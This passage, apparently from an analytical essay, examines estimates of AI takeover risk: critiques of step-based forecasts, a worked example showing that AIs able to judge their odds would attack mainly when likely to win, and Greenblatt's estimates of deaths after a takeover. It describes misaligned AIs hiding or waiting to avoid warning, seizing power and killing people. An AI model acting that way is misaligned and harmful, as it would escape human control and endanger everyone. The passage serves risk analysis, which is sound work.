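A list of steps is also bound to leave something out. Carlsmith lists the steps of one route to catastrophe, so his estimate of the risk is too low if there are other routes, and he would add a percentage point or two for them. Cappelen and colleagues list routes to survival, so their estimate is too high if they have missed one. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed this out and suggested that aligned AIs might keep the misaligned ones in check. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk and are happy to add Dung's suggestion as a fifth story. If it had a 20% chance of working when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. They doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive.

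Harms would replace the blogger's five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, or they might build it and things might still turn out fine. This makes double counting less likely, but it also hides what people do, because "fine" would cover both a victory over a hostile AI and a lucky success in training. A single overall number gives even less detail. One commenter on Harms's reply cites a survey of thousands of AI experts whose median answer was 5%, which doesn't show how many of them expected people to fight. A longer list of stages is therefore more useful for judging the NPC objection, even if its total is unreliable.

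### Resistance in the attacks that happen

Even a well-built risk estimate can mislead if it confuses the chance that people could defeat an AI with the chance that they would defeat one that attacked. The second chance should be lower, because an AI that can judge its odds will tend not to attack when it expects to lose.

Suppose that in 60% of possible cases the AI is overwhelming and resistance works only 5% of the time. In the other 40% the AI is weaker and resistance works 80% of the time. If every AI attacked, people would win

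0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80% = 3% + 32% = 35%

of the time. Now suppose that overwhelming AIs attack in 90% of cases and weaker ones in only 20%:

| | Overwhelming AI | Weaker AI | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Cases with an attack | 54% | 8% | 62% |
| People defeat the attack | 2.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| The AI takes over | 51.3% | 1.6% | 52.9% |

People win 9.1 of every 62 attacks, or about 15%. A defender of takeover stories can therefore show people losing most of the wars without assuming they are passive or incompetent.

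But the 15% badly understates how much people's strength reduces the risk. In 32% of all cases a weaker AI never attacks, and if it holds back because it expects to lose, people's strength has prevented the attack. The overall chance of takeover is 53%, compared with 65% if every AI attacked. If better defences reduced the share of overwhelming AIs from 60% to 40% and nothing else changed, the chance of takeover would fall to 37%. People would still lose about three quarters of the attacks, so judging the defences only by the battles would miss most of the benefit.

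Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise avoids this confusion because it is conditional on AIs having already sought power and done enormous damage. The blogger's last stage is easier to misread. His 20% is the chance that AI can't defeat humanity even though alignment has failed and no near-miss has led to a ban. As Harms points out, the AIs that get that far have given people no warning frightening enough to stop them. Such AIs are likely to be better than average at hiding or waiting, so confidence about beating AIs in general doesn't apply to them.

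### How many people would survive a takeover

Most of these estimates are about people losing power, not about how many would die. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest in which experts and skilled forecasters tried to change one another's minds, one argument for a low risk of extinction was that killing everyone is very hard. An attacker would have to reach people on remote islands, on ships at sea and in shelters. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, also treats extinction separately.

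In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if AIs took over. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and he excludes cases where they bought it from people and largely kept the deal. He guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

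He divides the chance of extinction among three causes:

- The AIs cover the Earth with industry, and people die as a side effect (15%).
- People die in the takeover itself, or because killing them helps the AIs keep power (5%).
- The AIs actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to death (4%).

The difficulty of killing everyone matters mainly for the second cause. During a war, survivors can hide and the AI has other priorities. Afterwards, the AI has centuries to act, and a remote island would not protect anyone if its factories boiled the oceans. Critics who say that no attack could reach everybody are therefore addressing the smaller part of Greenblatt's estimate.

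The larger part depends on whether the AIs would bother to spare people. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might spare people because it cared about them slightly, or because another powerful civilisation might reward it for doing so. He puts the chance of some small motive like these at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at 20%, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or locked in a race with one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

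A commenter objected that slight preferences usually lose out completely. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of all reachable resources might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI could have something it would rather do with a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that small share, and that people often are. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This makes his position consistent but leaves open whether an AI would care in this way, and the 85% is his guess about that.

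Resistance could raise or lower the number of deaths. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble taking over without doing so, and failed attempts could kill many people too. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to keep them alive. If resistance cut the chance of takeover from 50% to 30% but raised the chance of extinction after a takeover from 25% to 35%, the overall risk of extinction would fall only from 12.5% to 10.5%. That is a drop of about a sixth, compared with two fifths for the risk of takeover.

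Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction can also be used to compare forecasts of takeover with forecasts of extinction. Applied to Carlsmith's original 5%, it gives a risk of extinction of a little over 1%, and applied to his later figure, more than 2.5%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Assuming this could happen only through a takeover, he must either put the chance of takeover above 40% or think a takeover is more likely to lead to extinction than Greenblatt does.
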